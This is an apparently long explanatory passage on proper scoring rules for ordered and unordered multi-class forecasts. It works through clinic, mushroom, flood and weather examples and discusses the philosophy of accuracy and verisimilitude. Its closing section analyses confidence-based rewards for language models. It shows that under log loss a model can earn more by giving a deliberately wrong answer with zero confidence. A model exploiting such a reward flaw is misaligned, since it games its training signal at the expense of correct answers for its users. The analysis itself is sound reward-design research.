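A score that rewards near misses can rank one forecast above another that gave the truth more probability. If the growth is benign, the forecast (0.4, 0.6, 0) has a ranked probability score of 0.36, which is better than the 0.50 for (0.5, 0, 0.5). Log loss ranks them the other way. The ranked probability score's order seems right for a clinic, though anyone who agrees with José Bernardo that only the probability near the truth should count will see it as a fault.

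### Why log loss can't tell the forecasts apart

With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding a fixed amount for each outcome. The argument for this is short, at least for smooth penalties.

Let the penalty be f(r) when the growth is benign, g(r) when it is low-grade and h(r) when it is high-grade, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the true diagnosis. Suppose her honest probabilities are b, l and m, and she considers moving a tiny amount from benign to low-grade. Under a proper rule this can't lower her expected penalty, and neither can the opposite move, so the two effects must balance:

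b · f′(b) = l · g′(l).

If we instead keep b fixed and move probability between low-grade and high-grade, the left side doesn't change, so l · g′(l) has to stay the same while l varies. Since b can be as small as we like, this covers every l between 0 and 1. Therefore g′(l) = −c/l for some constant c, and g(l) is −c ln l plus a constant. The same reasoning applies to f and h, with the same c for all three. A designer can't even give high-grade cancer a steeper logarithm than the others, because that would be an outcome weight.

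The argument fails with two outcomes because each probability is 1 minus the other. Every two-outcome rule therefore depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that happened.

The Brier score does depend on how the forecaster split the remaining 0.5 between the two wrong answers, but not on which one got the larger share. It penalizes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) less than the other two forecasts in the table.

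### Turning a severity table into a penalty

Diagnoses don't always lie at even steps along a scale, and some sets of outcomes have no order at all. A designer can instead write down how bad each confusion is. Let D_jk be the severity of confusing outcome j with outcome k, with zeros for j = k. If the forecaster reports probabilities q and the outcome is y, the penalty is

Σ q_j D_jy − ½ Σ q_j q_k D_jk,

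where the first sum runs over every outcome j and the second over every ordered pair j, k.

The first term is the average severity of confusing the true diagnosis with one drawn at random from the reported probabilities. On its own it would be improper, because a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the diagnosis with the lowest expected severity. The second term subtracts half the average severity of confusing two diagnoses drawn independently from the forecast, which offsets the first term's penalty for reporting uncertainty.

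With a belief p, the excess expected penalty works out as

−½ Σ (p_j − q_j)(p_k − q_k) D_jk,

provided that D is symmetric. The rule is proper if this is never negative, which means that Σ d_j d_k D_jk must be zero or less for any numbers d that add up to zero. Mathematicians say that such a table is *of negative type*. The rule is strictly proper if the sum is below zero except when every d is zero.

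A table is of negative type exactly when the outcomes can be placed as points in space so that D_jk is the squared distance between j and k. A forecast is represented by the average of these points, weighted by its probabilities, and the penalty is the squared distance from that average to the point for the true outcome. The rule is proper because the expected squared distance is lowest at the average weighted by the forecaster's own beliefs.

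If every confusion has severity 1, the three diagnoses form an equilateral triangle and the penalty is half the Brier score. Raising the severity of confusing benign with high-grade stretches the triangle. Here are the penalties for the first and last forecasts when the growth is benign and the two neighbouring confusions each have severity 1:

| Benign and high-grade | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | Result |
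|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Half the Brier score |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.41 | Ranked probability score |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.61 | Strictly proper |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.81 | Proper, not strictly |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.01 | Improper |

The limit is 4 because the sides of the triangle are square roots of the severities, and the longest side can't exceed the sum of the other two. At 4, the triangle flattens into a line with low-grade at the midpoint. The forecast of a pathologist who is certain of low-grade then falls on the same point as the forecast of one who gives benign and high-grade 50% each, so the two always get the same penalty.

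At 5 no such triangle exists, and an honest report no longer minimizes the expected penalty. A pathologist who believes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) expects a penalty of 0.44 if she reports that belief, but only 0.35 if she reports (0.5, 0, 0.5), which rules out the diagnosis she considers most likely.

This limit comes from having a class in the middle. Take an app that identifies four mushrooms, two edible and two poisonous. If confusing the two species within either pair has severity 1, confusing an edible species with a poisonous one can have any severity above 0.5, even 1,000, and the rule is still strictly proper. There is no upper limit because the two pairs can be any distance apart in space. For a larger table, a computer can check whether D satisfies the condition.

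### Costs that depend on the direction of the mistake

A severity table has to be symmetric, so it can't make mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one count as worse than the reverse. Suppose a clinic uses an asymmetric table anyway, with severity 9 for probability placed on benign when the patient has cancer and severity 1 for probability placed on cancer when the growth is benign. The forecaster's best report is then her belief in cancer plus 0.4, so if she believes the probability of cancer is 0.1, her best report is 0.5.

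On an ordered scale, the clinic can use an asymmetric two-outcome rule at each cut instead of the Brier score. The beta rule from the earlier section, scaled so that the worst miss costs 3 and the worst false alarm costs 1, gives these penalties to a pathologist who is certain of a diagnosis:

| Certain of | Benign | Low-grade | High-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Low-grade | 1 | 0 | 3 |
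| High-grade | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The columns show the true diagnosis. The sum is strictly proper because the beta rule is, and the clinic can also multiply either cut by a question weight. But the sum can't make a two-step mistake worse than the two smaller mistakes added together. Calling a high-grade cancer benign is wrong at both cuts, so its penalty is always the sum of the penalties at those cuts, here 3 + 3. A severity table allowed a penalty of up to 4 where this sum would give 2, but it had to give a mistake the same penalty in both directions.

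A table of costs for actions is more flexible than either. Suppose a doctor chooses between sending the patient home, repeating the scan in three months and operating:

| | Benign | Low-grade | High-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Repeat the scan | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Operate | 5 | 3 | 0 |

As in the construction from a loss function, the pathologist's penalty is the loss that results from taking the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) leads to a repeat scan, with an expected loss of 1.7. The forecast (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) leads to an operation, with an expected loss of 2.8. If the growth is benign, the penalty is 1 for the first forecast and 5 for the second.

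This rule is proper for any costs, in any direction, but not strictly proper. Adding a tenth of the Brier score makes it strictly proper and changes the two penalties to 1.042 and 5.042.

### Why a list of thresholds isn't enough

For a yes-or-no event, a forecast is a single probability, and each choice between two actions depends on whether that probability is above or below a threshold. A proper scoring rule for such events can be specified by giving a weight to each threshold. With three possible diagnoses, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and a line across the triangle separates the forecasts that favor one action from those that favor the other.

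In the doctor's table, sending the patient home is better than repeating the scan if the probability of benign exceeds 3 times the probability of low-grade plus 12 times the probability of high-grade. If two patients each have an 80% chance of a benign growth, but the other 20% is low-grade for one and high-grade for the other, the doctor should send the first home and repeat the scan for the second. No threshold on the probability of a benign growth gives both decisions.

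Listing boundary lines instead of thresholds, with a weight for each, can describe any rule built from cuts, but not every proper rule. Suppose the doctor names the most likely diagnosis, with a penalty of 1 if she is wrong. The regions for the three diagnoses meet at the centre of the triangle, where all the probabilities are equal. The boundary between naming benign and naming low-grade stops there, because beyond that point high-grade is the most likely. But the boundary for a choice between only two actions runs all the way across the triangle. Adding up two-action decisions with positive weights can't remove part of a line, so no such sum produces this rule.

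A table with three actions always splits into separate two-action decisions when there are two outcomes, but it may not when there are three. With three outcomes, the designer therefore has to specify each decision as a whole, including how its options compare with one another.

### Making every correct classification beat every wrong one

Some machine-learning researchers want the score to depend on whether the top-ranked class was right. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) compares two forecasts when the second of three classes is the true one. The forecast (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) ranks the true class first and has a Brier score of 0.653. The forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) ranks a wrong class first but has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.520. The second forecast also scores better under log loss.

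They call a rule *superior* if every forecast that ranks the true class first scores better than every forecast that doesn't. To achieve this with c classes, they add (c − 1)/c to the Brier score, or ln c to log loss, whenever the top-ranked class is wrong. With three classes the Brier addition is 2/3, which raises the second forecast's penalty from 0.520 to 1.187.

The extra penalty keeps the rule strictly proper, even though it looks like an outcome weight. It is the zero-one score, which penalizes a forecast when the class it rates most likely does not occur. Honest forecasting minimizes the expected value of this penalty as well as the expected Brier score or log loss.

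*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) works out how large the addition needs to be with c classes. The worst Brier score for a correct classification approaches (c − 1)/c, when the forecast gives the true class barely more than 1/c and every other class slightly less. The best score for a wrong classification approaches 1/2, when the forecast is split almost evenly between the true class and one other. Any addition larger than the gap between these scores is enough. The gap is (c − 2)/(2c) for the Brier score and ln(c/2) for log loss. For the Brier score, it is zero with two classes and 1/6 with three, a quarter of the original 2/3.

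Propriety also depends on how the score treats ties for the highest probability. The software released with the 2024 paper counts a tie as correct if the true class is among those tied, so a forecaster who gives every class equal probability never receives the extra penalty. When that penalty is 2/3, someone who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) expects a loss of 0.953 from reporting that belief and 0.667 from reporting three equal probabilities. Fixing in advance which class wins a tie solves the problem. Ahmadian notes that trained networks almost never produce exact ties, so the flaw wouldn't have affected the published experiments.

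A bigger concern for those experiments is the size of the penalty. The software divides the Brier score by the number of classes but doesn't divide the penalty. With three classes, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of 2 to the undivided Brier score, which is twelve times the minimum. Ahmadian and colleagues report that their scores picked models that classified better, but a score with such a large penalty mostly measures how many classifications are wrong.

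Ahmadian's own experiment tested whether anything beyond the minimum helps. He trained networks to recognise images from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used different penalties only to decide which saved version of each network to keep. In the four hardest settings with ten classes, these were the averages for the Brier-based score:

| Addition for a wrong classification | Classification accuracy (macro-F1) | Calibration error |
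|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 |
| Just above the minimum, 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.208 |
| The 2024 value, 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.225 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of classification error and gives each class equal weight. Contrary to Ahmadian's expectation, it kept rising past the minimum, while the probabilities became less reliable. But over all eight combinations of collection and difficulty, the 2024 value scored only 0.0036 higher than the minimum, with a 95% interval from −0.0020 to 0.0092. In a further test with 47 classes, larger additions didn't improve macro-F1.

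The experiment also couldn't show whether superiority itself was responsible. Ahmadian included a comparison score that was supposed to put more weight on errors without being superior, but it turned out to be a rescaled version of the scores he was testing.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't show that superiority suits the doctor. In her case, with a benign growth as the truth, the two 2024 forecasts become (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.49, 0.51, 0). A superior rule must give the first a better score. But with the doctor's costs, the first leads her to operate on a healthy patient, at a cost of 5, while the second leads her to repeat the scan, at a cost of 1. Superiority makes sense when somebody will act on the top-ranked class alone and all wrong classes are equally bad.

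Ahmadian suggests that a full table of misclassification costs could replace the single addition and would plausibly keep the rule proper, though he doesn't prove it. The rule is proper if the score charges for acting on the class with the lowest expected cost, by the same argument as for any cost table, but generally not if it charges for acting on the most likely class. In that second case, if a pathologist believes the probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and reports them, her forecast is treated as "benign" and the patient is sent home, at an expected cost of 3.6. She could reduce that to 1.7 by misreporting low-grade as the most likely class, which would lead to the repeat scan.

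### Can a proper score respect closeness to the truth?

Philosophers have argued about near misses for a different reason. Many who study degrees of belief hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good in itself, and they measure accuracy with proper scoring rules. If closeness to the truth is also valuable, their measure of accuracy has to include it. Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that no proper scoring rule can include it.

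The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the flag of Suriname, which has one star, to illustrate the problem. One person is certain that the flag has two stars. Another gives equal probability to two and three. Both give zero probability to one star, but on Oddie's view the first person is more accurate because she puts all her probability on two, which is closer to the truth than three. The Brier score penalizes her more than the other person (2 versus 1.5), while the ranked probability score agrees with Oddie and penalizes her less (1 versus 1.25).

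But Oddie's requirement, which he calls *Proximity*, is broader than this example. If somebody spreads her probability over a set of possibilities, being certain of whichever one is closest to the truth must be at least as accurate. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, tests this on a solar system with three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another is evenly split between two and four. Every possibility they consider is off by one, so under Proximity the certain person must be at least as accurate. But the ranked probability score gives her the larger penalty, 1 compared with 0.5.

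Every strictly proper severity table has this property. The even split is the midpoint between two points equally far from the truth, so it is closer to the truth than either of them. The formula's first term, the average distance from the truth, satisfies Proximity and gives both people a penalty of 1. The second term subtracts an allowance for spread, which makes the rule proper but causes it to violate Proximity.

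Oddie's opponents could give up propriety instead, but it is hard to accept that a measure of accuracy can give someone a better expected score for believing something her evidence rules out. Schoenfield describes someone whose evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for eight planets and 0.1 for one, and rules out seven. If the penalty were simply the average distance from the true number, moving the 0.1 from one planet to seven would lower her expected penalty from 1.26 to 0.78, because seven is much nearer to the likely answer.

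Oddie also assumes that accuracy has a finite worst value, which isn't true of log loss. Log loss technically satisfies Proximity, because everyone who gives the truth zero probability gets the same infinite penalty. But it still doesn't reward closeness. If there are eight planets, someone certain that there are seven scores as badly as someone certain that there is one.

He also assumes that total inaccuracy is a weighted sum over propositions, such as "there are at least six planets" and "there are either one or eight". The weights matter because, as Schoenfield explains, when there are eight planets, a person certain of seven and a person certain of one are right about the same number of propositions. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proposed in 2006 to give more weight to the natural propositions. The ranked probability score does this by counting only propositions of the form "there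 are at least k planets", which gives the two people penalties of 1 and 7.

Oddie requires the weights to be zero or more, arguing that getting an answer wrong can't always improve accuracy. Some severity tables break that requirement. With severities of 1, 1 and 3, the penalty for the three diagnoses equals 1.5 times the Brier score for "is it benign?", plus 1.5 times the score for "is it high-grade?", minus 0.5 times the score for "is it low-grade?". This rule is still strictly proper. But Proximity still fails here even if negative weights are allowed, because the argument about midpoints applies to them too.

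The weights must also not depend on which answer is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein objected in 2018 that importance sometimes does depend on this. For example, facts about a person's well-being matter much more to you in a world where you meet and fall in love with them. He also showed that such weights stop a score from being strictly proper, as happens when the clinic multiplies its penalty after a cancer diagnosis.

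That leaves Proximity itself, which Schoenfield thinks is too strong. It assumes that only two things affect accuracy: how much probability the truth received and how close the rest was. She suggests that the evenness of the probability among false answers can count as well, and offers a weaker requirement. Take two forecasts that differ only because the probabilities of two answers are swapped. The forecast that gives the larger share to the nearer answer should be more accurate. (The farther answer must repeat all the nearer one's mistakes and add at least one more.)

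Suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy. One forecaster gives that combination a probability of 0.3, with 0.5 on hot and dry and 0.1 on each of the other two combinations. A second forecaster differs only in putting 0.5 on cool and dry and 0.1 on hot and dry. Adding the Brier scores for "hot" and "rainy" gives 0.40 for the first and 0.72 for the second. For particular sets of possibilities, Schoenfield proves that a strictly proper measure based on the Brier score always ranks such forecasts correctly. McCutcheon (2023), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, shows that a suitable proper measure exists for every set.

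Her reply seems convincing for a clinic. The two tumour forecasts at the start of this section differ by just such a swap, and a proper rule can prefer the better one. Proximity is also a doubtful guide when the mistakes lie in opposite directions. If the growth is low-grade, a pathologist who is evenly split between benign and high-grade leads the doctor to operate, a loss of 3 in her table, while one who is certain that it is benign leads the doctor to send the patient home, a loss of 4.

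However, rewarding evenness can worsen a forecaster's score when she learns something true. Suppose the growth is benign, and the pathologist gives that diagnosis a probability of 1/7 and the other two 3/7 each. She then learns that the growth isn't high-grade, so she raises benign to 1/4 and the remaining diagnosis to 3/4. She has ruled out a falsehood and given the truth more probability, but her Brier score worsens from 1.102 to 1.125. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis used cases like this in 2016 to argue that the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) replies that they overlook the fact that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others.

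The ranked probability score supports his point. When she rules out high-grade, her penalty falls from 0.92 to 0.56. If she had ruled out low-grade instead, it would have risen to 1.125, because three-quarters of her probability would be on the most serious diagnosis. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson still find such cases throughout the history of science and conclude that accuracy can't be the only thing that makes beliefs good. For the patient with a benign growth, though, the higher penalty is reasonable, because learning that the growth isn't low-grade makes an unnecessary operation more likely.

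## When the choice of scoring rule changes the result

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't do better than report them under any strictly proper rule, however the rule weights misses and false alarms. The threshold weight therefore matters only when forecasts are imperfect. Leonard Savage remarked in 1971 that reasons for choosing between scoring rules have to come from the ways real forecasters fall short of the ideal, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* takes this remark as its starting point.

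Because real forecasts are imperfect, the choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher, what a fitted model predicts, and what information a forecaster makes the effort to gather.

### Rankings of forecasters

The comparisons that found little difference between scoring rules mostly involved the Brier score, log loss and the spherical score, which all treat misses and false alarms symmetrically. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different rules lead to essentially the same rankings. Others later agreed, and this was the usual view for a long time.

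Merkle and Steyvers tried a wider range of rules on forecasts of world events, which members of the public had made on a research website. The users chose their own questions, so few of them had answered the same ones. The largest usable group was 10 people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions. Here are the ranks of five of them:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Beta rule, α = 9, β = 3 |
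|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No. 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No. 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| No. 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Across all ten forecasters, the rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The Brier score and the beta rule correlated at 0.81, yet one person still moved from sixth to first. This beta rule has a mean threshold of 0.75, so it suits somebody who minds false alarms more than misses. Merkle and Steyvers think most users would have the opposite preference for these questions, where an "event" was a change such as a new conflict. They used the rule only to see how far rankings can move.

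With only ten people, the estimate of 0.15 is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. A single forecast can also have a large effect on log loss. If somebody gives a probability of 0.0001 to an event that then occurs, her average log loss over 21 questions rises by 0.44, and the gap between the best and the worst of the ten was 0.59. The same mistake adds at most 0.05 to the Brier score, on which the gap was 0.22. Forecaster No. 1 came last on log loss because he or she often gave extreme probabilities and some of them were wrong. Whether those errors should lower a forecaster by seven places depends on the question about small probabilities on which Selten and the gamblers disagree.

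Merkle and Steyvers also compared each of 624 people, all of whom had answered at least eight questions, with the average forecast on the same questions. On the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%, which is the familiar "wisdom of crowds" effect. Under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%. That rule has a mean threshold of about 0.10, so it penalizes misses heavily. Merkle and Steyvers' explanation is that the average forecast did well when nothing changed but badly when something did. Individuals predicted upheaval more often and so avoided some of the largest penalties.

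The sample is much larger here, but Merkle and Steyvers searched for a rule that would make the effect disappear, and they don't recommend the one they found. For every rule they tried with α = β, the average still beat just over 80% of people. They also found that once they fixed the mean threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the other choices usually made little difference. So the cost ratio seems to deserve the most thought, but it isn't the only choice that matters. Log loss and the Brier score are equally symmetric, yet they ranked the ten forecasters very differently.

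### Errors of the same size

Some of these shifts are predictable. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and two forecasters miss the true frequency by 0.1 in opposite directions. The table gives the excess expected penalty for each:

| Report | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0105 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.0074 |

The first two columns show that log loss favours the less confident of two equal errors, as described earlier. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves that the spherical score favours the more confident one. Under log loss, a less confident report can score better even when its error is larger. For example, a report of 0.67 has a slightly lower excess than a report of 0.9 (0.042 against 0.044), although its error is 0.13 instead of 0.1.

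Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, found similar asymmetries in scores for forecasts of a quantity. For example, a quantity might follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters get the centre right, but one gives the standard deviation as 2 and the other as ½. Log loss gives the overly wide forecast an excess of 0.32 and the overly narrow one 0.81. The CRPS, the score used earlier for wind forecasts, reverses the order, with an excess of 0.092 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one.

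The CRPS result holds because the excess is the total squared gap between two cumulative curves, the forecast's and the true one, so swapping the curves leaves it unchanged. Forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore has the same excess as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. The curves in that second case are the ones for a forecast of ½ and a truth of 1, stretched sideways by a factor of two, which doubles the excess. This means that when the truth is 1, a forecast of 2 has twice the excess of a forecast of ½. The argument doesn't use the bell shape, so CRPS favours overconfidence in this sense for a distribution of any shape. For the normal and several other common distributions, log loss favours forecasts that are too wide, but for a few families it favours ones that are too narrow.

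The same leanings showed up in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading entrants in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths in the United States. The same entrants came first and last under both scores, but one team was sixth under log loss and second under CRPS, while another was fourth under log loss and eighth under CRPS. Teams with wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRPS, and teams with narrow forecasts at least as high under CRPS as under log loss. Retail sales forecasts from the M5 competition showed the same tendency.

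Log loss also favored lower forecasts of Covid deaths. When Buchweitz and colleagues shifted the forecasts up or down by the same amount, the downward shift got the better average score, which they attribute to the forecasts' long upper tails. A health service worried about running short of hospital beds would want the opposite, but it might never notice the mismatch, because people don't choose log loss to express a view about beds.

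### When one forecaster wins under every weight

A *Murphy diagram* plots each forecaster's average decision loss at every threshold from 0 to 1. It is like the decision curve used in medicine, but it shows losses instead of net benefit, so lower is better. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster has the better score under every proper rule, and nobody has to choose a weight. With the scaling that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, the area under the curve is the Brier score and the height at 0.5 is the share of wrong classifications.

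When two curves cross, the diagram shows who should prefer which forecaster. In the first section, an event had a true frequency of 0.3, one forecaster always said 0.5 and another always said 0.12. Log loss put the 0.5 forecaster ahead and the Brier score put the 0.12 forecaster ahead. With stakes of 1, their average losses at four thresholds are:

| Threshold | Always 0.5 | Always 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
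| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two forecasts lead to the same decisions at thresholds below 0.12 and above 0.5, so the flood agency, whose threshold is 0.05, would do equally well with either forecaster. Between 0.12 and 0.5, the curves cross at 0.3. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it favors the 0.12 forecaster, whose advantage above 0.3 is slightly larger than the other forecaster's advantage below it. Within this range, log loss gives more weight to lower thresholds, enough to favor the other forecaster.

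In the solar flare data, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean agency's at every threshold, and a lower curve than the Belgian forecasts at almost every threshold. On this record, no weighting of misses against false alarms would make the Korean forecasts the better choice. But the curves are estimates from a limited record, so a narrow lead at some threshold may be luck.

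We should expect such clear wins when both forecasters are calibrated and one knows everything the other knows and more. Extra information can't worsen a well-made decision at any threshold, because the person who has it could always ignore it. Curves cross when the forecasters know different things or when at least one is miscalibrated.

### Combining two forecasts

Tammet and colleagues studied which formula to use for combining two forecasts of the same event, in a program that must decide whether to send a possibly faulty answer for human review. Suppose two checkers each say that the probability of a fault is 0.3. If they looked at independent evidence, and a fault was as likely as not beforehand, the right method is to multiply their odds. This gives a probability of 0.155, lower than either forecast, because there are two separate reasons to think the answer is sound. Averaging the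 two probabilities gives 0.3.

If review is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5, averaging p₁ and p₂ always leads to the same decision as multiplying their odds. Multiplying the odds gives a probability above 0.5 when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1, and the average exceeds 0.5 under the same condition. But if a review costs a fifth of the loss from a fault, the threshold is 0.2, and averaging leads to a review that isn't worth its cost.

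In simulations of this case, with a loss of 1 for each fault released, averaging had an avoidable loss of 0.182 per answer at the threshold of 0.2. Multiplying the odds had an avoidable loss of 0.165, the lowest that any probability forecast could achieve. At a threshold of 0.5, the two methods had equal losses to four decimal places, so a test that only counts right and wrong classifications would not have shown the difference at 0.2.

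The stakes affect how much loss a wrong formula causes, but not which formula is right. Tammet and colleagues also simulated an ambiguous question with two equally likely readings, where each report was the probability under one reading. Averaging was correct in that case, and multiplying the odds led to greater losses at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. In both simulations the correct formula produced the true conditional probability, so the other formula could not have scored better in the long run under any proper rule.

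### Models too simple to be right everywhere

A statistical model is *misspecified* if no setting of its adjustable numbers makes all its probabilities correct. The choice of scoring rule determines where such a model's probabilities will be wrong, as in Buja and colleagues' spiral-ramp example.

Suppose half the days have low water, coded x = 1, and half have high water, coded x = 4. The true chances of a flood are 0.10 and 0.80. The model can only say that the probability is proportional to x, so its forecast for high water must be four times its forecast for low water. Given enough data, these are the forecasts that minimise each penalty:

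| Scoring rule | Low water (truth 0.10) | High water (truth 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.194 | 0.776 |
| Log loss | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Beta rule, α = 1, β = 3 | 0.170 | 0.681 |
| Beta rule, α = 2, β = 18 | 0.104 | 0.417 |

The last rule puts most of its weight on thresholds between 5% and 20%. The model fitted with it is almost exactly right at low water but inaccurate at high water. A campsite owner who closes when the risk exceeds 15% should prefer this model, because the one fitted with the Brier score would have him close on every low-water day. A factory that shuts down when the risk exceeds 60% needs the Brier model, because the other would keep it open during high water.

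The Brier score and log loss give nearly the same model in this example, but not always. Elliott and colleagues simulated four situations in which the true relationship was curved but the model set the log odds equal to θ times x. They fitted θ with a million observations, so chance had little effect. The situations differed in whether the true risk was symmetric around x = 0, meaning that the event is as likely at x as its absence is at −x, and in whether the data were spread evenly on both sides of 0.

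| Scoring rule | Both symmetric | Only the data symmetric | Only the risk symmetric | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Weight 1/t | 0.22 | −0.33 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Weight 1/(1 − t) | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

With full symmetry, the model's errors balance and every rule gives the same θ. When the risk is not symmetric, the two asymmetric rules give different answers. When the data are lopsided, even log loss and the Brier score differ. At x = 2 in the third situation, for example, the true probability is 0.65, but the model gives 0.77 if fitted with log loss and 0.73 if fitted with the Brier score. Someone with a threshold of 0.75 would act on the first estimate but not the second. Elliott and colleagues found that, at some high thresholds, replacing log loss with another symmetric rule changed the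 decision in about 15% of cases in the third situation and 17.5% in the fourth.

They chose these situations to show the effect and say that its size depends on the case. But if the model is correct, tailoring the scoring rule gains nothing in the long run, and log loss needs the least data to reach the true probabilities. A user therefore has to weigh how wrong the model might be against how much data she has. Elliott and colleagues consider it difficult to assume that the model is correct in most applications, especially when no theory supports it. That seems a fair reason, when data are plentiful, to fit the model with the rule one intends to judge it by.

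### What is worth finding out

So far the forecaster's information has been fixed, but the scoring rule also affects how hard she chooses to work. Economists define her incentive to study a question as how much she expects her score to improve if she reports her belief after studying instead of her current one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses this definition for forecasters who care only about the expected payment, and extends it to those who dislike risk. Both kinds study if the gain exceeds the cost of the work.

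The gain is an average of excess expected penalties, with the later belief as p and the present one as q, so only thresholds between the two beliefs contribute to it. Suppose a forecaster has time for one of two studies. She thinks a dam has a 1% chance of failing, and an inspection would change her estimate to 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal likelihood. She also thinks a river has a 50% chance of flooding, and checking the upstream gauges would change that estimate to 45% or 55%.

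| Study | Expected gain, Brier score | Expected gain, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0.00008 | 0.0050 |
| River | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

Studying the river is worth about 31 times as much as studying the dam under the Brier score, but the two are worth the same under log loss. If an authority would repair the dam at any risk above 0.5% and prepare for a flood at any risk above 5%, only studying the dam can change its decisions. The forecaster would report honestly under either rule, but the Brier score would give her more reason to study the river.

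Somebody who wants a forecaster to study one question can design the scoring rule for that purpose. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a forecaster who either makes the effort or doesn't, and a buyer whose payments must stay between fixed limits. The best rule has a V-shaped curve. Drawn in terms of penalties instead of payments, this curve is the tent of a rule with a single step. The best rule can do much better than a standard rule like the Brier score.

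If the rain forecaster from the first section who said 0.3 every day learned to read her colleague's pressure chart, she would say 0.9 on a quarter of days and 0.1 on the rest, and her average Brier penalty would fall by 0.12. Under a step at 0.3 that penalizes a miss by 1 and a false alarm by 0.43, her average penalty would fall by 0.214, although the largest possible penalty is still 1. If she needs a reduction of at least 0.15 to make reading the chart worth the effort, she will read it only under the step. The step works well because it is at her present belief, where she can't tell which action is better and almost any news will show her.

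The step still gives her no reason to find out whether a wet-looking day has a 40% or a 90% chance of rain, since both are above 0.3. Its threshold also comes from what she believes before she studies, not from anybody's costs, and the buyer has to know that belief in advance. A flood agency that acts whenever the chance of rain is above 0.05 would gain nothing from the pressure chart, because it would act at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9.

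### Rewards for language models

When a language model is trained to state its confidence, the scoring rule can also influence which answer it gives, just as it can when an examiner asks for a probability with each answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is one point for a right answer, minus a proper penalty on q. For any given answer, the model does best to set q to p, its true chance of being right. But the model also chooses which answer to give, and log loss and the Brier score affect that choice differently.

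With the Brier penalty, an honest model expects p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p, so it should give the answer most likely to be right. With log loss, it expects p minus the Shannon entropy of p, and that falls before it rises:

| Chance of being right | Point minus Brier penalty | Point minus log loss | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
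| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Under log loss, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.07 if it gives that answer. It can get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Its best answer gives a higher expected reward only when that answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Reducing the weight on log loss shrinks the problem but doesn't quite remove it. At a tenth of the weight, the expected reward still falls as the chance of being right rises, but only while that chance is below about 1 in 22,000.

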